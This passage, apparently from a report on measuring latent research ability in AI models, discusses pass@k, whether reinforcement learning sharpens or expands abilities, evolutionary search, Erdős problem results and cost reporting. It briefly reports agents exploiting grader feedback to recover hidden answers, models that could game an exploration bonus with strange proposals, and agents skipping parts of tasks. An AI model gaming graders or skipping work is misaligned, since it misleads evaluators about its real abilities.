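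Two problems are a very small sample, and perplexity averages over all the words in a solution, so it can hide the few that matter. Suppose a 1,000-word solution includes ten decisive words, and the base model gives each a probability of 1 in 100. The perplexity is less than 5% higher than if the model had given those words a probability of 1, but the chance that the base model would produce all ten is 1 in 10²⁰. A solution can therefore have an ordinary perplexity even though the base model would practically never write it.

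Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model, gave a different result. A distilled version of the mathematics model stayed well above its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. This is a useful check on the method because it shows that pass@k can rise at large k when a model acquires new solutions.

### Lucky answers

A model can give a correct final answer without solving the problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and someone guessing blindly in that range will find the right one within 1,024 tries 64% of the time. A model that can only narrow the answer down to 50 plausible numbers will guess it within 64 tries 73% of the time. A base model that makes varied guesses would therefore catch up with a trained model that keeps repeating one wrong answer, even if the trained model reasons better.

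To address this, Yue and colleagues checked solutions by hand. On the hardest school problems that each model had solved, they found valid reasoning at least once for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. For AIME, they first removed the problems that a model could guess without reasoning. On the hardest of the rest, they found valid reasoning for five of six problems solved by the base model, leaving out one ambiguous case, and for four of six solved by the trained model. So the base model reached some correct answers through valid reasoning, but six problems are too few to show how much of its lead at large k came from luck.

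*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used another model to check many more solutions. Its measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought, the written reasoning that leads to it, are correct. The estimator is the same as for pass@k, but with a smaller count of successes. If only one of the two successful attempts out of 200 had valid reasoning, CoT-Pass@100 would be 50%, compared with a pass@100 of 75%.

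They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using the DAPO method. By the ordinary measure, which checks only the final answer, the base model caught up on AIME 2024 and 2025, as in the earlier study. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 problems are the better evidence because they came out after the base model's training data ended. The difference was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, perhaps because the training data contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

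The judge was a model with 8 billion parameters, so its errors could bias the comparison. Accepting flawed reasoning would tend to help the base model at large k, where one accepted solution is enough, so the true gap would be larger than the measured one. Rejecting valid reasoning is more worrying, because Wen and colleagues require the reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, and a base model may reach a correct answer through sound reasoning but leave out steps. They judged each solution several times and checked some of the hardest cases by hand, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

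They also explain why training on answers alone could improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. Checking the answer is an imperfect way of grading the reasoning, with hit rate α and false-positive rate β. As with the random scoring errors described earlier, training favours correct reasoning if α is larger than β. The argument fails on problems where a model habitually reaches the right answer by a wrong method. After 180 steps of their own training run, almost every answer was right, but many correct answers to the easier problems still relied on flawed reasoning.

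Yue and colleagues also found crossing curves in programming, where luck is a less convincing explanation because a program has to pass a whole set of tests. However, Wen and colleagues cite another study in which a trained model kept its lead over its base model on a newer set of programming problems.

An evaluator can guard against luck by calculating how often guessing would produce the same result. This also answers, in practice, the objection that "the model can produce it" means nothing because a language model gives every text some probability. Suppose a model finds the correct answer to an AIME problem in 3 of 1,024 attempts. A blind guesser would do at least that well on a given problem 8.5% of the time, or on two or three problems in a set of 30. Six correct answers would be much better evidence, because a blind guesser has only about a 2% chance of getting six or more on even one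 of the 30 problems.

Research proposals can't be compared with blind guesses, but the evaluator can use a much weaker model as a baseline. She can mix the two models' proposals and have experts grade them without knowing which model wrote each one. If the experts rate proposals as excellent about equally often for both models, those ratings probably reflect flukes or the experts' mistakes. If the rate is ten times higher for the model under test, it is reasonable to say that model has a latent ability.

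### Lost variety

Training can make a model better at each step and still leave it less likely than the untrained model to solve a problem when k, the number of attempts per problem, is large. This happens because its attempts become too similar. If a hundred attempts all begin with the same mistaken idea, they are hardly more likely to produce a solution than one attempt.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, separated these two effects. They trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning and tested it on 120 AIME problems. In 16 attempts at a problem, the base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings, and the trained model produced 3.2. The trained model began with "Alright, I have this problem" so consistently that the researchers tested the effect of this habit alone. Making the base model start with the word "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain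 from training.

They then built a hybrid of the two models. At each position, the hybrid compares the word that each model ranks as most likely to come next. If the two words match, it samples the next word from the base model as usual. If they differ, it uses the trained model's word. They differed at about 4% of positions.

| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
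| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

The hybrid, which borrows a few of the trained model's word choices, solved more problems than either model did alone, so those choices were evidently useful. An evaluator who looked only at the first two rows would miss this and conclude that training had added nothing at 256 attempts. The hybrid's lead over the trained model is statistically significant. Its lead over the base model is about as large, but the confidence interval just includes zero. A larger Qwen model showed the same pattern.

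Choosing at random between whole answers from the two models worked less well. Such a mixture, with the same pass@1 as the hybrid, reached 61.45% at 256 attempts. The comparison favours the hybrid in one way, because each of its attempts requires running both models.

The same study tested a literal form of sharpening, in which training only makes the base model's likeliest answers more frequent. If that were all training did, sampling in a way that favours those answers should give the same benefit without training. On a set of easier problems, this recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from training, depending on the model. On AIME it gave no consistent gain. However, the sampling method had trouble with long answers, and 22% of its AIME responses ended without an answer, compared with 12% with normal sampling. The experiment shows that this substitute for training does not work well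 on hard problems, but the base model may still have been able to produce correct solutions that were not among its likeliest answers.

Making the trained model's word choices more random does not seem to restore the variety of whole approaches it has lost. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's randomness to match the base model's, it did slightly better, but the base model still outperformed it.

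Another remedy is to reward variety during training. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, added an exploration bonus, an extra reward for attempts that differ from the others. They compared the model's internal representations of the attempts rather than their wording, and pass@k improved. Such a bonus could help uncover a rare research ability, but a model can game it, like any other reward, by making proposals that are merely strange.

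### Evidence that training adds solutions

The clearest contrary results come from agents, models that act in several steps and use tools. *KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, trained the model GLM 4.5 Air to search large collections of documents. One task was to write reports combining findings from a collection of about 27 million biomedical abstracts. Reports could receive partial credit, so the study measured max@k, the best score among k attempts. After three rounds of training, max@k had risen at every k tested. A single attempt by the trained model scored as well as the best of eight by the base model, and the trained model's best of two scored higher than the base model's best of 16.

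On another task, *KARL* tracked individual questions. The trained model solved at least once 37.2% of the questions that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. These questions were not used in training, because the researchers had removed every question that the base model always or never solved.

Sixteen attempts are too few to support the study's claim that training goes beyond sharpening. A model that solves a question 1% of the time has an 85% chance of failing 16 times in a row. If training raised its success rate to 3%, it would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 new attempts. Tripling the frequency of solutions the model could already find would therefore be enough to explain the result. In most of the mathematics studies, too, trained models were still ahead at 16 attempts.

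Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, sampled 64 attempts per problem and varied how many searches an agent could make in each attempt. Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of searching. More attempts cannot always make up for fewer searches. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent first has to find out who the director is, so an agent that can search only once per attempt may fail however often it tries.

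They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 questions and tested it on 100 problems of each of three types:

| Type of problem | Solved by base model | Solved by trained model | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searching | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the last type, the curves crossed in the opposite direction to those of Yue and colleagues. The base model scored slightly higher with one attempt, at 36.3% against 33.5%, but the trained model scored higher after about four attempts.

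The differences are small. Six mathematics problems were gained or lost even though the training had no overall effect on mathematics, so six changes in another row are unremarkable. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. For both types of search problem together, a split at least as uneven as the observed ten gains and two losses would occur about 4% of the time, which is moderate evidence of a real improvement. The researchers also tried an exploration bonus for finding new combinations of documents, but it did worse than ordinary training on the last type of problem, with four gained and three lost.

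Zhai and colleagues call their result an expansion of capability, but they attribute it to reweighting, in which training makes the base model's more successful strategies more frequent. This sounds close to sharpening, and part of the dispute is about words. A strategy that works once in 10,000 attempts is unlikely to succeed when the base model is tested 64 times, even though the model can already produce it. If training raises the success rate to one in 20, researchers can fairly disagree about whether the model has gained a new capability. The practical change for an evaluator with a fixed budget is the same under either description.

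### Longer training and other starting points

Some researchers think the early studies stopped training too soon. According to Wen and colleagues, the 2025 paper *ProRL* found new patterns of reasoning after prolonged reinforcement learning. The paper suggested that earlier experiments may have kept to a single subject and ended before models had time to explore. It also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

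*Ring-Zero* (2026) tracked pass@1024 while training a model with a trillion parameters. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. *Ring-Zero* interprets this as expansion followed by sharpening. Some of the early rise may simply come from the model learning to format its answers, which *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found is mainly what short training runs teach. In that study, 2,000 further steps did improve the model's reasoning, and its accuracy under lenient marking rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

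Averages can also hide an expansion in what a model can solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. A fair number became solvable during training, but the overall pass@256 didn't show this because a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. This is the second history in the example of 100 problems. A falling curve therefore doesn't prove that the model learned nothing from training.

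If so, a better choice of training problems might keep the gains and avoid some of the losses. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary RLVR slightly lowered average pass@256 compared with the base models. Training with their curriculum raised it, and the trained models solved some problems that the base models had not.

The starting model also matters. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a model partway through pretraining, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When the same model was first trained on example solutions, pass@32 rose a great deal, then fell slightly during the reinforcement learning that followed. The examples may already have brought out most of what reinforcement learning could have added.

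### What separates the studies

| Study | Starting model | Task | Largest k | Change at that k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Base models, or fine-tuned ones for code and images | Mathematics, code, images | 128 to 1,024 | Usually lower |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B base model | Competition mathematics | 256 | None |
| *Ring-Zero* | Base model with a trillion parameters | Reasoning problems | 1,024 | Higher early on, then flat |
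| Zhai and colleagues | Fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model | Questions that need searching | 64 | Slightly higher |
| *KARL* | GLM 4.5 Air | Searching and writing reports | 16 | Higher |

The studies with tools found gains, but they also used the fewest attempts, so the base models might have caught up at 1,024 attempts. The experiment by Zhai and colleagues comes closest to isolating the type of task, because one trained model gained on search problems but not on mathematics. But the model's training included search problems and no mathematics, so the difference may come from what it practised rather than from the tools.

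The amount of training doesn't cleanly separate the two groups of studies either. More steps lowered pass@256 when a model was trained on 2,000 mathematics problems, whereas *ProRL* associates longer training with new reasoning. The variety of the training problems may explain this difference better than the number of steps, but none of these studies varied both in the same experiment. The starting model also explains only part of the disagreement. Zhai and colleagues found a gain with a model that had already been fine-tuned, although the results in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* suggest a small loss in that case.

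The evidence suggests that much of what reinforcement learning adds at first is greater reliability on problems that the base model can already solve sometimes. Training can also enable the model to solve some new problems, particularly early on, so the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that reinforcement learning "only sharpens" existing abilities. It also often leaves the model unable to solve some problems that the base model could. Which effect is larger depends on the training recipe, so the evaluator can't assume that testing either model will reveal everything the other can do.

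### What this means for research ability

Most of these results come from problems that a model can attempt in a few minutes and a computer can check at almost no cost. If an attempt at research costs $300, making 1,024 attempts at one problem costs about $307,000, and doing the same for 30 problems, the number in the AIME test, would cost more than $9 million. Tests of research ability will usually have to use a much smaller k, where a trained model is likely to look better than its base model whether or not it has learned anything new.

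pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the success. For a model that writes one excellent proposal in a thousand, pass@1000 is 63%, but with the grader from the earlier example, 98% of the proposals that pass would still be failures. A high pass@k for research shows that the ability is there to find. It becomes useful only with a much better grader.

Loss of variety is probably more harmful in research than in mathematics, where a second solution to the same competition problem adds nothing. A laboratory may need only one excellent proposal out of a thousand and has little use for the average one. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, training on measured results improved the average idea but not the best one, which is the kind of outcome that crossing curves would predict.

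The search tasks resemble research more closely than the mathematics tasks do, because a good second step depends on the result of the first. The gains on the search tasks give some reason to expect that training can improve research skills beyond making them more reliable. But the questions had known answers, and the model didn't have to decide which questions were worth asking.

An evaluator who can run 1,000 attempts at a research task should divide them between the base model and one or more trained versions, including one from early in training. Running them all on the final model would take somewhat less effort, but if that model failed every time, she would not know whether training had removed an ability the base model had.

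## Searching with feedback, and what discovery systems show

A search with feedback keeps some of what failed attempts got right, whereas independent sampling discards all of it. A grader scores each round of attempts, and the model varies the best ones to produce the next round.

Suppose a program needs six changes before it works, and each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of making any given change. An attempt that starts from the original program makes all six about one time in a million. If each change raises the score, and every new attempt starts from the best program so far, the model needs about 24 attempts on average. This assumes that the changes don't interfere with each other and that no attempt undoes an earlier one. An evaluator who looked only at independent attempts would conclude that the task was far beyond the model's ability.

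The search needs fewer attempts only because the grader gives partial credit. If the grader rewarded only the finished program, the search would again need a million attempts. A search can also get stuck when two changes raise the score only if made together. Training on partial credit uses the same kind of signal to change a model's weights, while a search leaves the weights unchanged and stores its progress in the attempts.

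### An evolutionary search, step by step

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to improve computer programs. Its method is called evolutionary because it repeatedly varies programs and selects among them:

1. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes a grader that runs any version of the program and returns a score.
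2. The system picks a promising version from its database and puts it in a prompt, along with some other versions and their scores.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The grader runs the changed program. It can begin with easy tests, so that weak versions cost little.
5. The system stores the new version with its score and goes back to step 2. It also keeps some versions that differ from the current best, in case one of them leads further.

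*How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note from METR, which measures AI capabilities, quotes DeepMind's claim that AlphaEvolve sped up one calculation used in training its Gemini models by 23%. This cut total training time by 1%. An earlier DeepMind system, FunSearch, generated millions of programs while looking for large cap sets, which are sets of points with no three in a line. Only a few programs produced the record set of 512 points in eight dimensions. FunSearch could use such rare successes because a computer could check every candidate exactly.

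The grader therefore has to score every candidate without human help, be practical to run thousands of times or more, and give higher scores to candidates that are closer to the goal. Someone who can write such a grader has already found a way to measure progress on the research question as a number, which for many questions is a large part of the work.

Searching with feedback also requires a grader that is hard to fool. In independent sampling, a bad result that fools the grader doesn't affect later samples, but in an evolutionary search it gets a high score and becomes the starting point for the next round. The agents in Wen, Qiu and colleagues' experiment that changed one prediction at a time to recover hidden answers were exploiting feedback in the same way.

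### Open problems with an exact grader

A proof checker avoids most of these errors. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized, all open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose the ones that seemed most difficult and interesting. A human solution to any of them would have deserved a paper in a high-level journal.

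The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It works alone, without internet access, and can run Lean and other mathematical software without limit. Each attempt is therefore a long search with feedback, which ends when the model succeeds, spends $300 or has worked for 72 hours. A separate checker then confirms that the proof is complete and that the model has not altered the statement.

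GPT-6 Astra, in a version from before its release, solved 2 of the 68. Four other models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom also gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and varying set-ups, and it eventually solved five:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
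| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, is to find how small the largest number in a set of n whole numbers can be if every subset has a different sum. Doubling each time (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) gives a largest number of 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős conjectured that no set could improve on this by more than a constant factor, but Astra's counterexample shows that some sets can.

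Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so its ability on them was hardly hidden, and the solutions to each seem to contain three distinct arguments. The other three solved problems are closer to the case that concerns an evaluator, because every success on them cost more than $300 and a test strictly limited to the standard budget would have missed all three. But larger budgets and additional attempts did not help on most of the problems on the list.

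A model can also fail this test because of the work needed to write a proof in Lean. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, gives the example of an OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem. The written proof was 18 pages, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep earlier result missing from Lean's library.

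A valid proof can also settle the wrong question. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues ran a search agent and used Lean to grade its proofs. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the agent tried 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine, which came from seven problems. Only four of the seven were unambiguously solved. In another, the word "density" had several possible meanings, and the agent had settled the problem for only some of them.

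By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the test's results page, listed 17 of the 68 open problems as solved, with or without AI. Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof.

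If each family has one main result, about 156 results have a Lean proof. The 372 families are about 9% of the problems posed, and the Lean-checked results are about 4%. Both percentages are rough because a family may not correspond to exactly one problem. The model may also have solved some of the remaining 3,600 or so problems, since OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. But the company puts the number of unsolved problems in the thousands.

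Errors appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, one with a sign error in an argument and two that depended on that argument, and revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the problems, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Who found the problems matters for judging how well OpenAI checks its own work, but not for judging whether the proofs are right.

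Outside checking has covered only a small part of the collection. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts close to his own field and considered seven of them relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. Infobae also reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician writes that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems, so even finding the errors may take experts a long time.

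The withdrawals do not show that the other manuscripts are wrong. The Lean proofs are strong evidence that the model can solve some research problems, but they do not show whether those problems were worth solving or whether the results are new.

### Where discoveries have become more frequent

If searches like these were widely useful, the rate of discovery should be increasing. METR's note looks for such an increase in public records and finds large differences between fields.

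The sharpest rise is in software vulnerabilities. The developers of cURL, a tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 in 2026 by late June. For OpenSSL, an encryption library, the count rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 in 2026 by early August, and METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of these. But more severe vulnerabilities increased less, and the number that attackers are known to have exploited rose only slightly, so the totals probably exaggerate the change.

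The increase in mathematics is smaller and harder to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server roughly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, but paper counts are a poor measure of discoveries. AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists in 2026, which METR considers weak evidence of faster progress.

METR followed seven long-running series of records in optimization, where people try to improve a number such as the running time of a program, and found no clear acceleration. In a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, five contributions credited to AI account for a fairly small share of the progress. The chess program Stockfish has had one accepted change credited to a language model, which made it 0.6% faster. METR finds this puzzling because several groups have reported good results from using language models for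 optimization.

It is especially puzzling here, because optimization problems usually have the kind of grader that an evolutionary search needs. METR suggests several possible explanations for the differences between fields:

- People may have spent much more on searching for vulnerabilities.
- Some fields may be harder for language models than others.
- AI companies may keep their improvements secret.
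- The records may be better in some fields than in others.

The number of available targets may also matter. If a model has a 1% chance of success on each target, trying it once on each of 1,000 programs or open problems should produce about ten discoveries, while a single attempt to beat one record will probably fail. A field with many targets can therefore produce a stream of discoveries even if the success rate on each target is low. These discoveries are still useful evidence that the ability exists, but they are weak evidence of how the model would do on a specific problem that someone wants solved.

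### Crediting the model, the search or the grader

A discovery made by a search depends on the model that produced the candidates, the procedure that kept and varied them, and the grader that identified the successful ones. It also depends on the people who chose the problem and built the system. An evaluator can separate these contributions by changing one at a time and keeping the rest the same.

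The Erdős test compared different models with the same tools, grader and nominal budget. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, while the other four models failed on both. Those four had only one attempt at each problem, but a difference that large is hard to attribute to luck or to the search.

There is less evidence about how much the search procedure helps. Adamczewski and Bloom gave their agents an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers and let them delegate work to copies of themselves. In an earlier test on different conjectures, neither feature had improved on a simple agent with minimal tools. A fairer test of an elaborate search is to compare it with independent attempts by the same model, using the same budget and grading. If the independent attempts succeed as often, the search adds little.

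Sometimes a model could already solve an open problem, but nobody had asked it to. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes an open problem that two people first solved using GPT-5.4 Pro. When Epoch then gave the problem to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in its own agent software, all three solved it at least some of the time. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by TheZvi, quotes a report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable proved in ordinary chat that non-sofic groups exist. This result, first announced for Astra, settled a long-standing open question in algebra.

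These are among the best examples of latent research ability, because the later models could apparently solve the problems and nobody knew it. But the people who repeated the results already knew that a model could solve the problem, and for the groups they also knew which way the answer went, so they knew where to spend money and when to keep trying. Someone without that knowledge would have to test the same models on many problems that the models cannot solve.

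Human choices can matter even when a model writes the whole proof. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a $1 million prize. OpenAI says that it started work after hearing a rumour, later traced to two mathematicians working on the problem, and that the group of agents that found the solution had received guidance. The agents spent 88 hours on the problem and produced about 130 billion tokens. The Next Web reports that there were about 10,000 agents and that OpenAI puts the cost in the millions of dollars. The two mathematicians accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which it denies.

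When successes are rare, the results depend heavily on the grader, because nobody would find the successes without it. Whether that counts against the model depends on who can supply the grader. A model that needs Lean to find its one good proof in a thousand can already do useful mathematics, because anyone can download Lean. If it takes a panel of experts to find a model's one good proposal in a thousand, the model is far less useful, even if p is the same.

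### Reporting the cost of a success

The Erdős results also show how much a reported cost depends on whether it includes failed attempts. Astra's 14 successful attempts cost $326 each on average, but all attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $15,700 per successful attempt and $44,000 per problem solved. Reporting only the $326 figure would have been accurate, but would have made each success seem about 50 times cheaper than it was. Under the standard budget, Astra solved the two easiest of the five problems at a cost of about $10,000 per problem.

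The same question arises about ten results OpenAI announced in August, for which it reported about $2,000 in computing costs. An expert interviewed in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* objected that this figure left out unsuccessful attempts and problems the model did not solve. For the October release, OpenAI says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If the failures took equally long, the total would be about 32 hours for each published family of results. The true figure may be higher, because failures tend to run until the budget runs out, as Astra's did in the standard Erdős test.

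A useful report of a discovery would therefore include at least the following:

1. The total cost of all attempts, divided by the number of distinct successes.
2. The number of problems tried and the number of attempts at each, including the problems with no success.
3. The choices that people made: who picked the problems and why, what the prompts said, who wrote the grader, whether anyone gave guidance along the way, and who selected the results to publish.

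OpenAI's October release meets part of this standard by including the number of problems and estimates of the computing used. It omits the prompts, which an independent panel of mathematicians had urged companies to disclose, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Sutherland has also asked OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems. With those, other researchers could identify which kinds of problem the model fails on and test later models on the same list.

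Who chose the questions matters especially for judging research ability. According to Infobae's November report, several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not reply when a magazine asked about this. If the model did choose good questions, that would be evidence of an ability that the Erdős test can't measure, because people supplied all 68 conjectures.

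### Where models can check their own work

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research offers an explanation of why AI agents do so well at some long tasks and so badly at others. He describes software projects that would take a person months or years, on which agents could make a great deal of progress when the results were easy and cheap to check. An agent can write its own tests, see what fails, fix it and continue until the budget runs out. It still makes bad decisions, but the tests expose many of them before they ruin the project.

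He estimated in March 2026 that publicly available models could complete half of such tasks that would take a person between a month and several years, if the tasks needed no new ideas. These tasks were about 20 times as long as those the models could complete half the time in METR's standard set. He had expected them to be about four times as long.

When a task is easy to check, developers can use the check as a reward during training, and the model can use it while working. Greenblatt thinks the second use matters more. In his view, performance falls most between tasks that a model can check itself and tasks that only its developers can readily check, and much less between those and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If he is right, improving the grader used in training will not be enough for research, because the model also needs a way to tell during a project whether its work is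 going well.

Elsewhere he considers poor judgement mostly a real limit. When he tried to automate small safety research projects, the agents made bad choices or misjudged results as good. He could often compensate by having them work much more thoroughly, which meant more low-value work. On a harder AI research task, the agents mostly made small adjustments and were not good at finding ideas or deciding which to pursue. Different prompts and agent software made surprisingly little difference to his results on large tasks, which is some evidence against a simple failure of elicitation.

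Alternatively, models may have better judgement than they show. Some of Greenblatt's own observations fit this view. He concluded that good agent software brings out more ability than he had thought, and he suspects that some apparent stupidity comes from bad incentives in training. Claude Opus 4.5 often skipped large parts of a task until he changed the instructions and software. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied also gave up on reasonable ideas early, with money left to spend, which can look like an inability to recognise a promising idea.

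Greenblatt's explanation of where judgement comes from is compatible with both views. He suggests that it comes mainly from pretraining or from reinforcement learning in the same field, and that it carries over poorly between fields. A model could therefore have learned something about good research from its training text without later being trained to act on it, or it could have learned very little.

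An evaluator could test this with the records of failed projects. Experts would mark where the agent chose badly and say what they would have chosen instead. The evaluator would then describe each situation to a fresh copy of the model and ask it to choose between the two decisions, presenting them in both orders. She would also need to include some of the agent's good decisions, so that a model couldn't score well by always recommending a change. If the fresh copy usually chose correctly, the model would have the judgement but fail to use it during a long project. If it kept making the same bad choices however she asked, Greenblatt's explanation would be more likely.

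His explanation currently has somewhat better support for the models he used, because poor judgement remained after he tried several ways to improve the results. But his evidence comes from a small number of projects in early 2026, and he did not test judgement separately from persistence or attention to instructions.

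## When no attempt succeeds

An evaluator who makes 300 attempts at a research task and sees 300 failures has not shown that the success rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, all 300 attempts would still fail about 5% of the time. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which a run of n failures would have exactly that 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

| Failures, with no success | 95% upper bound on p | Chance of this result if p is 1 in 2,000 | Cost at $300 per attempt |
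|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 99% | $9,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 86% | $90,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 61% | $300,000 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% | $1.8 million |

Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model succeeds once in 2,000 attempts on average and a 50% chance that it never succeeds. After 300 failures, the chance that it has the rare ability has dropped only to 46%. It takes about 6,000 failures to bring that down to 5%.

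The bound also assumes a perfect grader. If the grader recognises only half of the true successes, 300 rejected attempts give a bound of 2% instead of 1%. If the 300 attempts were split into ten at each of 30 problems, the 1% bound applies to the average success rate across the problems. For any single problem, ten failures are consistent with a success rate as high as 26%.

Running thousands more attempts is rarely practical, so the researcher has to learn more from each failure. There are several ways to do this, but most tend to make the model look less capable than it is.

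### Partial credit

In 2026, a researcher asked 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. In the experiment, two players debate which digit an image shows. One argues for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they take turns revealing single pixels. A small network that sees only six pixels then picks the winner. A correct program has to train this judge and make the players search ahead for good moves. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct program, gave each model three attempts, and counted how many requirements each attempt met.

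Attempts met more and more of the requirements from GPT-3.5 onward, starting about three years before the pass/fail results changed. Pass/fail grading made the ability seem to arrive all at once, because almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed. GPT-3.5 could define the network but didn't train it on sparse pixels, or had the players move at random. One of o1's three attempts was the first to contain a real search and a real debate. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote programs that looked mostly correct but had subtle errors. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts substantially reproduced the experiment.

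As with the 20-step projects earlier, complete successes stay rare until nearly every part is reliable. If a model met each of the 14 requirements 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would succeed in only 4% of attempts. At 95%, it would succeed in 49%.

This was one task with one author, who wrote the requirements and counted how many each program met. The paper had been public for years, so later models may have seen more discussion of it, or code for it. A count also gives every requirement the same weight. One of the subtle errors was a missing minus sign on the liar's turns, which made the two players cooperate instead of compete. A program with only that error might meet 13 of the 14 requirements and still be useless as an experiment.

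Partial credit is therefore better for comparing models than for estimating p. It can also show where a model gets stuck. If each requirement is met in at least one attempt but no attempt meets them all, more attempts may be enough to produce a complete success. If one requirement is never met, more attempts at the whole task are probably a waste of money until she understands why.

However, the attempts have to be good enough for the grader to tell them apart. The researcher points out that the programs from 2023 were so far from correct that a checker would have had almost nothing to grade, and the task would have looked impossible to verify. The same list of requirements became useful once the models improved.

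### Milestones

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to turn partial progress into a probability in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They divided a task into stages, called milestones, and ran the agent several times from the start of each one, as if it had already completed the earlier stages. The estimate for the whole task is the product

P(task) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stages 1 and 2) × …

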